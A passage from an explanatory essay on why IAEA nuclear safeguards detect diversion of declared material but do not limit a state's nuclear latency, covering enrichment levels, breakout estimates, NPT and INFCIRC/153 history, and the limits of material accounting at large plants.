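# Why nuclear safeguards detect diversion but do not prevent latency, and the parallel with AI

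## Enrichment, latency and safeguards: the basic terms

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements, seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, uses to check that states keep their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The IAEA applies them under agreements with individual states. Most of these agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. It also keeps the right to develop nuclear energy, which many parties take to include enriching uranium.

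A state that fully uses this right can come close to having a bomb while inspectors are still visiting its enrichment plants, as Iran did before June 2025. People who design agreements on artificial intelligence have borrowed from nuclear safeguards and may face the same problem, because the computing power and research that an agreement permits could bring a state close to a capability that the agreement forbids.

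### Uranium, from ore to weapons-grade

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction because each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Canada's CANDU reactors run on natural uranium, but most reactors need a larger share of uranium-235, as the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023) explains. Enrichment is the process that raises this share.

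The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about one percent. Most plants today use gas centrifuges. The uranium is first converted into uranium hexafluoride, a waxy solid that turns to gas at a little over 56 degrees Celsius. The gas then enters a metal cylinder spinning at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute. Molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, while those containing uranium-235 stay nearer the center. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. A single centrifuge enriches the uranium very little, so operators connect many of them into cascades, in which the richer stream from one stage feeds the next. According to Scientific American, the process is repeated 10 to 20 times.

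The table lists the usual enrichment levels. Its last column shows how much uranium at each level would contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA uses as its planning figure for one bomb.

| Share of uranium-235 | Where it occurs | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | about 3,600 kg |
| 3 to 5% | Fuel for most power reactors | about 625 kg (at 4%) |
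| 20% | Some research reactors; "highly enriched" starts here | 125 kg |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | about 42 kg |
| about 90% | Weapons-grade | about 28 kg |

Power-reactor fuel, enriched to 3 to 5 percent, cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The less enriched the uranium, the more of it a chain reaction needs, and at that level the quantity is impractical for any deliverable weapon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. "Weapons-grade" describes the enrichment that nuclear-armed states prefer because it allows a smaller and lighter weapon, but a crude device could use 60 percent material, according to an expert quoted in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classifies all uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as "direct use" material, meaning that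 a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further.

The same plant can make both fuel and bomb material because a centrifuge works the same way on uranium gas at any level of enrichment. To go from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium, an operator sends the enriched gas through more stages, either by changing the connections between cascades or by feeding the product back in.

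Most of the enrichment work comes early, as the table shows. Going from natural uranium to 4 percent means removing nearly 3,000 kg of uranium-238 for every 25 kg of uranium-235. Going from 60 to 90 percent means removing only about 14 kg more. (A real plant loses some uranium-235 in the poorer stream, so it needs more natural uranium than the table suggests.) Each later step also involves much less gas, which a small number of centrifuges can process quickly. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, whose formula is more complex than this subtraction but shows the same pattern. A state with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment that a bomb requires. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes the effort remaining from 20 or 60 percent material as "relatively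 little".

### Plutonium, the other route

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The spent fuel holds plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. Reprocessing separates them chemically, without centrifuges, because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is only 8 kg of plutonium.

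Reprocessing has a civilian purpose too, since reactors can burn plutonium mixed with uranium as fuel. But separated plutonium is very hard to guard by inspection alone. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, writes in a Harvard Belfer Center paper that a state could remove it from safeguards in the time it takes to move a container from storage. The dispute over Iran has been mainly about uranium, and the usual measure of how close a state is to a bomb is based on enrichment.

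### Being able to build a bomb, and meaning to

A state has nuclear latency when it has the material, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon quickly but has not built one. Hedging is the policy of developing or keeping that ability as an option for later. In an earlier article, Levite placed hedging between pursuing nuclear weapons and abandoning a weapons program.

Writers define "latency" differently. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Levite and Dalton (2026) reserve the term for capabilities that a state has accumulated without intending a weapons option. If the state does intend one, they call it hedging. They call the most advanced form of hedging the nuclear threshold, at which a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Many South Korean politicians openly call for "nuclear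 latency", which would be hedging by these definitions. Carlson uses latency for the technical capability, whatever the motive. That wider sense is more practical for discussing inspection, because inspectors can measure plants and material but not motives. Levite and Dalton stress that intentions are hard to read from outside, and compare the early stages of a nuclear program to the lower part of a mountain path, where casual hikers mix with climbers bound for the summit.

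Japan is the standard example of a latent state without weapons. It has had many of the necessary technical capabilities since the 1970s, above all in reprocessing, and Levite and Dalton judge that it could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months". They find little public evidence of active plans to do so, although the government is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, which commit Japan not to possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Japan may therefore need about as little time to build a bomb as a threshold state. It differs in what its government appears to want, which can change in less time than it takes to build a reprocessing plant.

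### Breakout, the covert path and weaponization

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The calculation normally assumes that the state uses its declared plants, which inspectors know about, and starts from the uranium it already has. It ends when the enriched uranium gas for one bomb is ready, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* on breakout calculations makes clear, so it excludes the time needed to build the bomb. It also does not measure intent. Politicians and journalists often use the term without agreeing on what it covers, which the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* criticizes. Some analysts deliberately give it a wider meaning.

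A state might instead make its weapons material at plants that inspectors do not know about. Levite and Dalton call this "sneak-out". They presume that secrecy would make it slower than breakout at declared plants, but consider the difference extremely difficult to estimate. Even an exact breakout estimate therefore cannot be used to predict how soon a secret plant could produce the material.

Weaponization is the work that remains once a state has the material, by either path. The state has to turn the uranium from gas into metal, shape a core, combine it with explosives and other components, and fit the result to a missile or another means of delivery. It can develop many of the non-nuclear parts beforehand. Some of that work also has ordinary industrial or military uses, and Carlson expects parts of it to be very difficult for inspectors to detect.

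Estimates for Iran show how much longer it can take to build a weapon than to produce the uranium for it. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at "probably less than one week", the Congressional Research Service reports. In April 2022 a State Department official estimated that weaponization would take about a year. Neither estimate covers secret plants. The US government long thought Iran more likely to use these than its declared plants, although neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran was producing bomb material in secret. The weaponization estimate was three years old by May 2025 and may have been out of date, but a working bomb would probably still have taken months longer than the uranium.

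Adding such figures together can also overstate the time to a weapon, because a state can work on the material and the device at the same time. When Iran and six powers concluded their nuclear deal in 2015, US intelligence estimated that weaponization would take a year, and the deal's limits were meant to keep Iran a year away from having enough material. The estimated time to a weapon was still about one year.

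### Three questions about a nuclear program

An outsider worried about a state's nuclear program may want to know whether the state has diverted declared material from peaceful use, whether it has undeclared material, and how soon it could build a bomb. A reassuring answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Governments created safeguards to check declared material and later extended them to undeclared material, but never intended them to limit how soon a state could build a bomb.

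The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that the use stays peaceful. It had about 270 safeguards inspectors around 2020, according to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. If the inspectorate concludes that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

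An NPT party without nuclear weapons normally has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. Their oldest concern is diversion, which the IAEA defines for these agreements as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives or for "purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, the IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. But inspectors cannot physically stop a state from taking its own uranium. Carlson argues that safeguards can prevent diversion, as the NPT intends, only to the extent that the risk of timely detection deters a government from trying.

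Inspectors have to search differently for undeclared material because they have no list to check. A comprehensive agreement has always covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors concentrated on declared stocks until Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered in 1991. Under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

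The IAEA still reports separately on declared nuclear material and on undeclared material or activities. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could say this only of declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. This narrower conclusion leaves open the possibility of a covert path, though it is not an accusation.

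The IAEA's general objectives under comprehensive safeguards agreements are to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. None of these concerns how soon a state could build a bomb. A country can satisfy inspectors on all three and still shorten its breakout time from year to year, provided it declares the new centrifuges and the uranium they produce. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state could even reach the nuclear threshold while complying with the NPT and its safeguards agreement.

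According to the Department of Energy, IAEA analysts estimate how long a state would need to acquire the material for one weapon, and use the estimate to decide what to inspect and how often. A shorter time can lead to more frequent inspections, but the standard safeguards agreement does not require the state to lengthen it.

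## 1946 to 1971: why states accepted inspection but kept the right to enrich

In 1946 the United States proposed that no country should own the plants that make bomb material. By 1971 states had instead settled on a model safeguards agreement that allowed a state to own such plants if it declared its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. This concession left latency lawful, but industrial countries would probably not have joined a worldwide treaty without it.

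### The 1946 case for international ownership

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for safeguards against the military use of atomic energy. In the same declaration, they cautioned that no system of safeguards would by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from producing atomic weapons (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, 2020).

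In 1946 a US State Department committee published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who led its board of consultants. The consultants first studied whether inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, and unanimously concluded that a ban resting on inspection alone offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare".

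The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from the premise that civilian and military atomic work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium. If a treaty let nations run such reactors and banned only the bomb, an inspector would see nearly the same activity whether or not a government planned a weapon, and would have to judge its intentions.

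Rivalry between states would make the inspector's job even harder. Each government would know that its rivals could convert their plants to weapons work, and that an atomic bomb is most dangerous as a surprise. Fear that rivals were cheating would give a government a reason to start secret work. Whatever states had promised, the consultants also expected them to expand their nuclear industry and "build a reserve for military potentialities", which analysts today would call hedging.

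Staffing was another problem. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, the enrichment technology of the time, would need 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of guarding against diversion. The IAEA's entire inspectorate was smaller than that around 2020, though it had cameras and instruments that nobody had in 1946. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants doubted that talented people would want such a "dreary task". They also thought that inspectors who only policed would fall behind the technology, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants but added that it was "not a law of nature", and centrifuges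 later made it possible to enrich uranium in far smaller plants with much less power.

The consultants therefore proposed to end nations' legal right to carry out the dangerous steps. An international agency would own the uranium ore and run the plants that produced bomb material. Nations and private companies would keep as much freedom as possible in research and other work. Inspectors would still be essential, but their task would be simpler. If only the agency may mine uranium, then a mine opened by anyone else is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The consultants called this a "red light", and nobody would have to wait for evidence that the ore was going into a bomb.

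International ownership could not physically stop a government from seizing an agency plant on its own territory, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated such a seizure as the clearest possible sign of danger. The plan offered an earlier and less ambiguous warning than a ban on weapons alone, because a state heading for a bomb would have to break the rules at one of the first steps. Under a weapons ban, it could complete most of the steps before breaking any rule.

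### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto in the Security Council. It also wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before international control began. The US plan put control first, so the United States would have kept its bombs while other countries opened their territory to inspection and gave up any program of their own. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and the plan failed.

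Nuclear trade grew anyway. Carlson and colleagues recount that countries exporting reactors and fuel began to require buyers to promise peaceful use, and that some sent their own inspectors to check. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency. The new agency, the IAEA, would spread nuclear technology while checking that recipients did not use its help for military ends. It began work in 1957.

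The IAEA's founding Statute retains traces of the 1946 plan. The Agency may acquire nuclear plants and store fissile material, but members have no duty to hand over either, and the Statute requires respect for "the sovereign rights of States". Safeguards apply to projects that the Agency assists or where states ask for them, so a country could have inspectors at one imported reactor and an uninspected program elsewhere.

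Article XII.A.5 could have limited stockpiles. Under this clause, the Agency may require a state that reprocesses spent fuel to hand over any recovered material "over what is needed" for specified peaceful uses. The stated purpose is to prevent stockpiling, and the state can get the material back when it has a peaceful use for it. Such a rule addresses latency directly, since it limits the material a government has on hand if it later decides to build a weapon.

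However, the clause applies only to the same assisted projects and requested arrangements. It concerns material recovered in reprocessing or produced as a by-product, so it does not obviously cover what an enrichment plant makes on purpose. The Agency left the clause unused for at least two decades. In 1977 the IAEA Bulletin reported that an Agency study had tentatively concluded it might be "timely to consider activating" this authority. By then most new safeguards agreements followed a model that contained no such clause.

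### What the treaty forbids and what it permits

By the 1960s more countries were building reactors, and governments feared that some would use them to develop weapons. Negotiators in Geneva began discussing a non-proliferation treaty in the mid-1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in June 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970.

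The main promise of the states without nuclear weapons is in Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they agree "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The article mentions neither enrichment nor plutonium, and the treaty does not define when manufacture begins. Article II prohibits the bomb and whatever work counts as manufacturing it, but not all the earlier steps that the 1946 consultants had wanted to prohibit.

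Article III.1 requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The earlier system covered only particular plants and shipments. The safeguards have the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a state keeps its promises, with the aim of "preventing diversion" of nuclear energy to weapons. Article III also requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

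Article IV preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others to get the bomb. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The notice must describe those events.

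These articles were part of a bargain in which states without the bomb agreed not to build one while they remained in the treaty. In return they expected access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed all parties to negotiate towards ending the arms race. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) links these provisions to the view, held by some supporters of the treaty, that any state could deter another with a small number of nuclear weapons but that all would be better off without them. On this view, the treaty had to reward states for abstaining and let them leave if they felt threatened.

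Articles IV and X together let a state enrich and stockpile uranium under inspection, then withdraw on three months' notice. In records discussed in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, US officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw. The US government, which had done most to write the treaty, therefore knew that preventing diversion would not prevent latency. Closing that gap would have meant reopening the bargain, since industrial states were already uneasy about how much the treaty required of them.

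### What the industrial states feared

West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn commercial secrets. The nuclear-weapon states, some of them competitors in the same markets, had no obligation to accept inspection. To ease these concerns, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open US nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those directly related to national security. A paper published by the U.S. Department of State after that offer notes that the IAEA had not yet developed detailed procedures for safeguarding enrichment plants. Few countries had such plants. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, the US government at first assumed that only the Soviet Union and Britain would join it in making nuclear fuel.

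The treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. In April 1970 the Agency's Board of Governors set up a committee, open to all members, to draft the terms. Nearly 50 states took part. The committee met 82 times and finished in March 1971.

The industrial states had considerable leverage because several had signed the treaty but would ratify it only if they found the safeguards acceptable. The West German delegate Werner Ungerer recalled this in *Safeguards*, a set of five short memoirs by members of the committee. He wrote that these states feared discrimination in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and that failure in the committee would have impeded ratification in several countries. He valued the limits on the inspectors most. They would normally visit only "strategic points" in each plant, agreed in advance, and stay within a maximum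 inspection time. They would collect only the information they needed, and a state could refuse individual inspectors.

Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote in the same collection that the job of safeguards was to "detect and thereby deter". Imai did not expect inspectors to catch anyone in the act, and wanted them to rely heavily on each state's own accounting of its material. Imai also thought that inspections should not resemble spying or feel like "Big Brother's watch", and that companies should be able to keep their processes private.

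The US and Soviet members had few objections to this. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission stressed that inspectors would still verify a state's figures with independent measurements. But the Agency lacked the resources to run the whole accounting system itself, and Kratzer thought that doing so would require too much intrusion into plants. I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet member of the Board, praised the draft for taking "full account of the sovereign rights of States". In these accounts the participants argued about cost, secrecy and intrusion. None of the five mentions a limit on enrichment or stockpiles.

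### What the model agreement requires

The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. This template has no legal force until a state and the Agency conclude an agreement based on it.

Paragraph 1 commits the state to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses peacefully. Their "exclusive purpose" is to check that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. Paragraph 2 gives the Agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all this material. The word "all" later became important in the search for secret programs.

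Paragraph 4 reflects the industrial states' worries. It requires the Agency to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development, avoid undue interference in its peaceful activities, and respect prudent management of its plants. Other paragraphs limit routine inspections to the minimum needed and forbid inspectors to operate a facility or direct its staff.

Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Inspectors mainly audit and measure the material, with seals and cameras as support.

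The Agency's Statute lets it examine and approve the design of projects it assists. INFCIRC/153 only requires the state to describe each plant so that the Agency can plan its inspections. For a new plant, the state must do this as early as possible before nuclear material enters it. The deadline is not tied to the start of construction, so a government could be well advanced in building an enrichment plant before having to disclose the plant. Safeguards also do not apply to uranium mining or ore processing, whereas the 1946 plan would have started control at the mine.

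### No limit on enrichment, stocks or centrifuges

INFCIRC/153 sets no limit on enrichment level, the size of a state's stock or the number of centrifuges. A state does not have to show that it needs the uranium it enriches. The table compares what a state can decide with what it owes the inspectors in return.

| What a state can decide for itself | What the model agreement requires |
|---|---|
| How highly to enrich uranium | Report the enrichment level; above 5 percent, accept a higher ceiling on inspection time and shorter notice |
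| How much enriched uranium to keep | Record and report the stock, and let inspectors measure it |
| How many centrifuges to run | Describe the plant, including its nominal capacity, and report relevant changes in advance |
| Whether to use nuclear material for military purposes other than explosives | Tell the IAEA, and agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply |

Higher enrichment leads to more inspection, but it is never grounds under the text for requiring a state to stop enriching. For larger plants that handle uranium above 5 percent, the ceiling on routine inspection is at least 450 inspector-days a year. Inspectors can make routine visits to these plants on 24 hours' notice, compared with a week for most others.

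The text also gives little weight to reactor-grade uranium. It measures material in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

*effective kilograms = weight in kg × (share of uranium-235)²*

This formula counts 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent as about 15 effective kilograms. It counts 3,000 kg at 4 percent as only 4.8 (3,000 × 0.04 × 0.04), although that stock contains nearly five times as much uranium-235. A facility whose stock and yearly throughput both stay at or below 5 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. The formula makes sense for detecting theft or diversion, since nobody can use 4 percent uranium directly in a bomb. But it is a poor guide to latency, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches 4 percent.

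### The exemption for naval fuel

The last row of the table comes from paragraph 14. The IAEA Statute rules out any military use of the Agency's help, but the treaty prohibits only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Some countries wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered warships, and some submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

Under paragraph 14, a state can take material out of safeguards for a military use of this kind. It must promise not to make explosives from the material while it is outside safeguards, and must confirm that the use does not break any promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, such as one made to a foreign supplier. The state and the Agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and the state reports the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Safeguards resume when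 the material returns to peaceful use.

The Agency must give its agreement "as promptly as possible", and that agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. A state could therefore legally hold weapons-grade uranium as submarine fuel without inspectors checking that it was still there. This is a larger gap in safeguards than the freedom to enrich, where inspectors at least see the material. Carlson and colleagues reported in May 2020 that no state had yet used the provision and that no approved model existed for the arrangements it requires.

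### Does "preventing diversion" mean more than detecting it?

Critics of enrichment cite the wording of Article III.1. They argue that if safeguards exist with a view to "preventing" diversion, a state should not have plants where inspectors could raise the alarm only after it was too late. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center takes this position, arguing that inspectors cannot detect diversion from fuel-making plants early and reliably enough to prevent a bomb. It cites the 1946 consultants in support.

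In 1961 an IAEA document defined safeguards as measures "to prevent loss or diversion", though they consisted of records, reports and inspections. According to a declassified arms control history released by the U.S. Department of State, Soviet negotiators used "preventing diversion" and "exclusive purpose" in a draft of September 1967. The committee that turned the Non-Proliferation Treaty into working rules in 1970 and 1971 wrote of verification, detection and deterrence. Kratzer, who attended, observed that nobody had ever invented a foolproof system for detecting wrongdoing, "much less preventing" it.

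Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, which refers to timely detection, appears in the half of the document that deals with procedures. Carlson and colleagues therefore read it as the objective of those procedures, and look for the purpose of the whole system in Article III.1 and the opening paragraphs. On their reading, the Agency has a broader duty to establish that no material has gone into weapons, but it is still not responsible for how much material a state has.

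Even a system that prevented every diversion would not prevent latency. VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna, understands diversion as using material for a purpose that a safeguards agreement forbids. A state that enriches uranium to 60 percent, declares it and stores it has not diverted it.

The critics' legal reading is therefore weak, but their practical point is sound. Detecting diversion prevents a bomb only if someone has time to respond, and nothing in the model agreement guarantees that time.

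### Is there a right to enrich?

Iran and many other states read Article IV as protecting enrichment because it refers to the "production" of nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) disagreed, noting that the treaty neither explicitly grants a right to enrichment or plutonium separation nor specifically prohibits them. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center goes further and urges the United States to oppose enrichment where it can.

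The treaty's text supports the Carnegie Endowment's description best. But international law generally lets a state do what no rule forbids, so a government does not need an explicit right to enrich. As the critics themselves complain, the United States also came to accept fuel-making in Europe and Japan, which made it harder to tell other countries that the treaty did not allow it.

The distinction matters more for what other countries may do. If Article IV guaranteed enrichment, a state might claim that suppliers had to help it. The US government rejected this in the statement published as New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, arguing that suppliers must maintain effective export controls and should halt nuclear assistance to any state that violates Article II. Without a guarantee, suppliers can refuse to sell centrifuges, and governments can negotiate limits that go beyond the treaty.

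The UN Security Council can also override whatever freedom Article IV protects. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reports that the Council required Iran to suspend enrichment after the IAEA found violations of Iran's safeguards agreement. The case reached the Council because of those violations and the questions they raised about Iran's intentions. If Iran had declared everything from the start, the IAEA would have had no such violations to report, however many centrifuges Iran was running.

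## 1971 to 1997: how inspectors detect diversion, and what Iraq showed

The model safeguards agreement of 1971 required the IAEA to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, but did not define how much was significant or how soon detection had to come. Over the next two decades the Agency and its advisers set numbers for both and designed routine inspections around them. These inspections covered the places a state had declared. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium, partly at a site they visited regularly, and the IAEA began to look harder for what states had not declared.

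### How inspectors check a declaration

Each state runs its own system for tracking nuclear material and reports to the IAEA what it holds, what enters and leaves each plant, and what it imports and exports. Inspectors start from these figures. According to an IAEA brochure on safeguards, most of the information the Agency uses comes from the state it is checking.

The state also describes the design of each plant, and inspectors walk through the building to check the description. They look for pipes or openings that could let material leave unmeasured, and choose where to take measurements and mount cameras. This is hard at a large reprocessing plant, where more than 1,000 pipes and instrument lines pass through the radiation shielding.

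The IAEA compares the next step, accounting, to a bank audit. Inspectors check the plant's books against the state's reports, then check that the material is there. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, and use radiation detectors to estimate how much uranium or plutonium a container holds without opening it. They send samples to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria when they need a precise result. They need such tests because a state could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the length of a visit. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists both tricks.

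Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor facilities between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. Some cameras and instruments send their data to the IAEA remotely. The IAEA depends on this equipment because it has only about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. They spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, an average of 11 days per location. If a state removes the equipment, inspectors lose "continuity of knowledge". According to an article republished by Georgia Tech, later access may not be enough to establish what happened during the gap.

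Since the mid-1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces in and around plants to collect dust. A laboratory can determine the enrichment of uranium from a particle smaller than a speck of dust, though the analysis takes days or weeks. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that has declared only reactor fuel is strong evidence that something is wrong, but inspectors can't tell from it how much highly enriched uranium the plant made.

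If the results do not match the declaration, the Agency first asks the state to explain. It reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors once a year.

### The material balance

Counting works for fuel assemblies, but many plants handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas. There the operator periodically measures everything in the plant and draws up a material balance:

*unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

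Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg and finds 104 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for.

The 6 kg may never have left the building. Powder sticks to equipment, waste is hard to measure, and every measurement has some error. Suppose the errors together have a standard deviation of 4 kg, or 1 percent of the year's receipts, and follow a normal distribution. Even if nobody has taken anything, the balance will come out at least 6.6 kg short about one year in twenty. Inspectors who want false alarms in no more than 5 percent of years must therefore set the alarm threshold at 6.6 kg, so a shortfall of 6 kg will not trigger it.

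But a 6 kg shortfall could also mean that someone took 8 kg, the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb, and the errors hid 2 kg of the loss. With the alarm set at 6.6 kg, inspectors would miss an 8 kg diversion more than a third of the time. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 13 kg.

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more diversions but cause more false alarms. In the 1970s the IAEA's technical advisers recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) points out that false alarms interrupt production and can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) argued for accepting more false alarms,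 as airport passengers have done since the attacks of September 2001.

A real shortfall can take years to explain. At a plutonium fuel plant that opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988, powder built up inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator's instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut open the boxes, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced in late 1996 that it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg. Lyman does not suggest that anyone diverted the plutonium, but for years the inspectors' measurements were not precise enough to rule it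 out.

### Miller's 246 kilograms

The problem is worse at larger plants, because measurement error grows with the amount of material handled while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what this meant for a reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, with a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

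Lyman sets out the calculation. The IAEA had a formula for the smallest loss that it could expect accounting to detect:

*E = 3.29 × measurement error × plutonium handled between stocktakings*

The factor 3.29 corresponds to a 95 percent chance of detection with 5 percent false alarms. Miller assumed an error of 1 percent, then the international standard, and one stocktaking a year. The result was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. (This implies that about 7,500 kg passes through the plant each year.)

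A loss of 246 kg is, by definition, one that inspectors would detect 95 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, accounting alone would raise the alarm about half the time if 123 kg were missing. If 8 kg were missing, it would do so about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. Better instruments would help, but even with an error of 0.3 percent, the loss that inspectors would detect 95 percent of the time would be about 74 kg. Kuperman and colleagues found that the IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent in 2001.

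The IAEA knew it could not meet the 8 kg goal at large plants by accounting alone. For some years it used a looser goal, based on what existing instruments could detect, then dropped that goal from the inspection criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard. Lyman suspects the change also hid how poorly accounting performed.

The Agency also relied on surveillance to make up for weak accounting, since anyone stealing plutonium would have to get it past cameras, seals and radiation monitors. Just after a plant dissolves the spent fuel, 8 kg of plutonium is spread through about 4,000 liters of intensely radioactive liquid, which would be very hard to remove unnoticed. Near the end, the same amount may fit into 30 or 40 liters. Kuperman and colleagues accept that cameras and seals are useful, but note that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many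 pipes, valves and tanks for either to cover. They do not consider surveillance a substitute for better accounting.

More frequent accounting is another remedy, since less plutonium passes through a plant in a week than in a year. Miller calculated that weekly stocktakings would allow inspectors to detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the plutonium inside running equipment, and these estimates are less certain.

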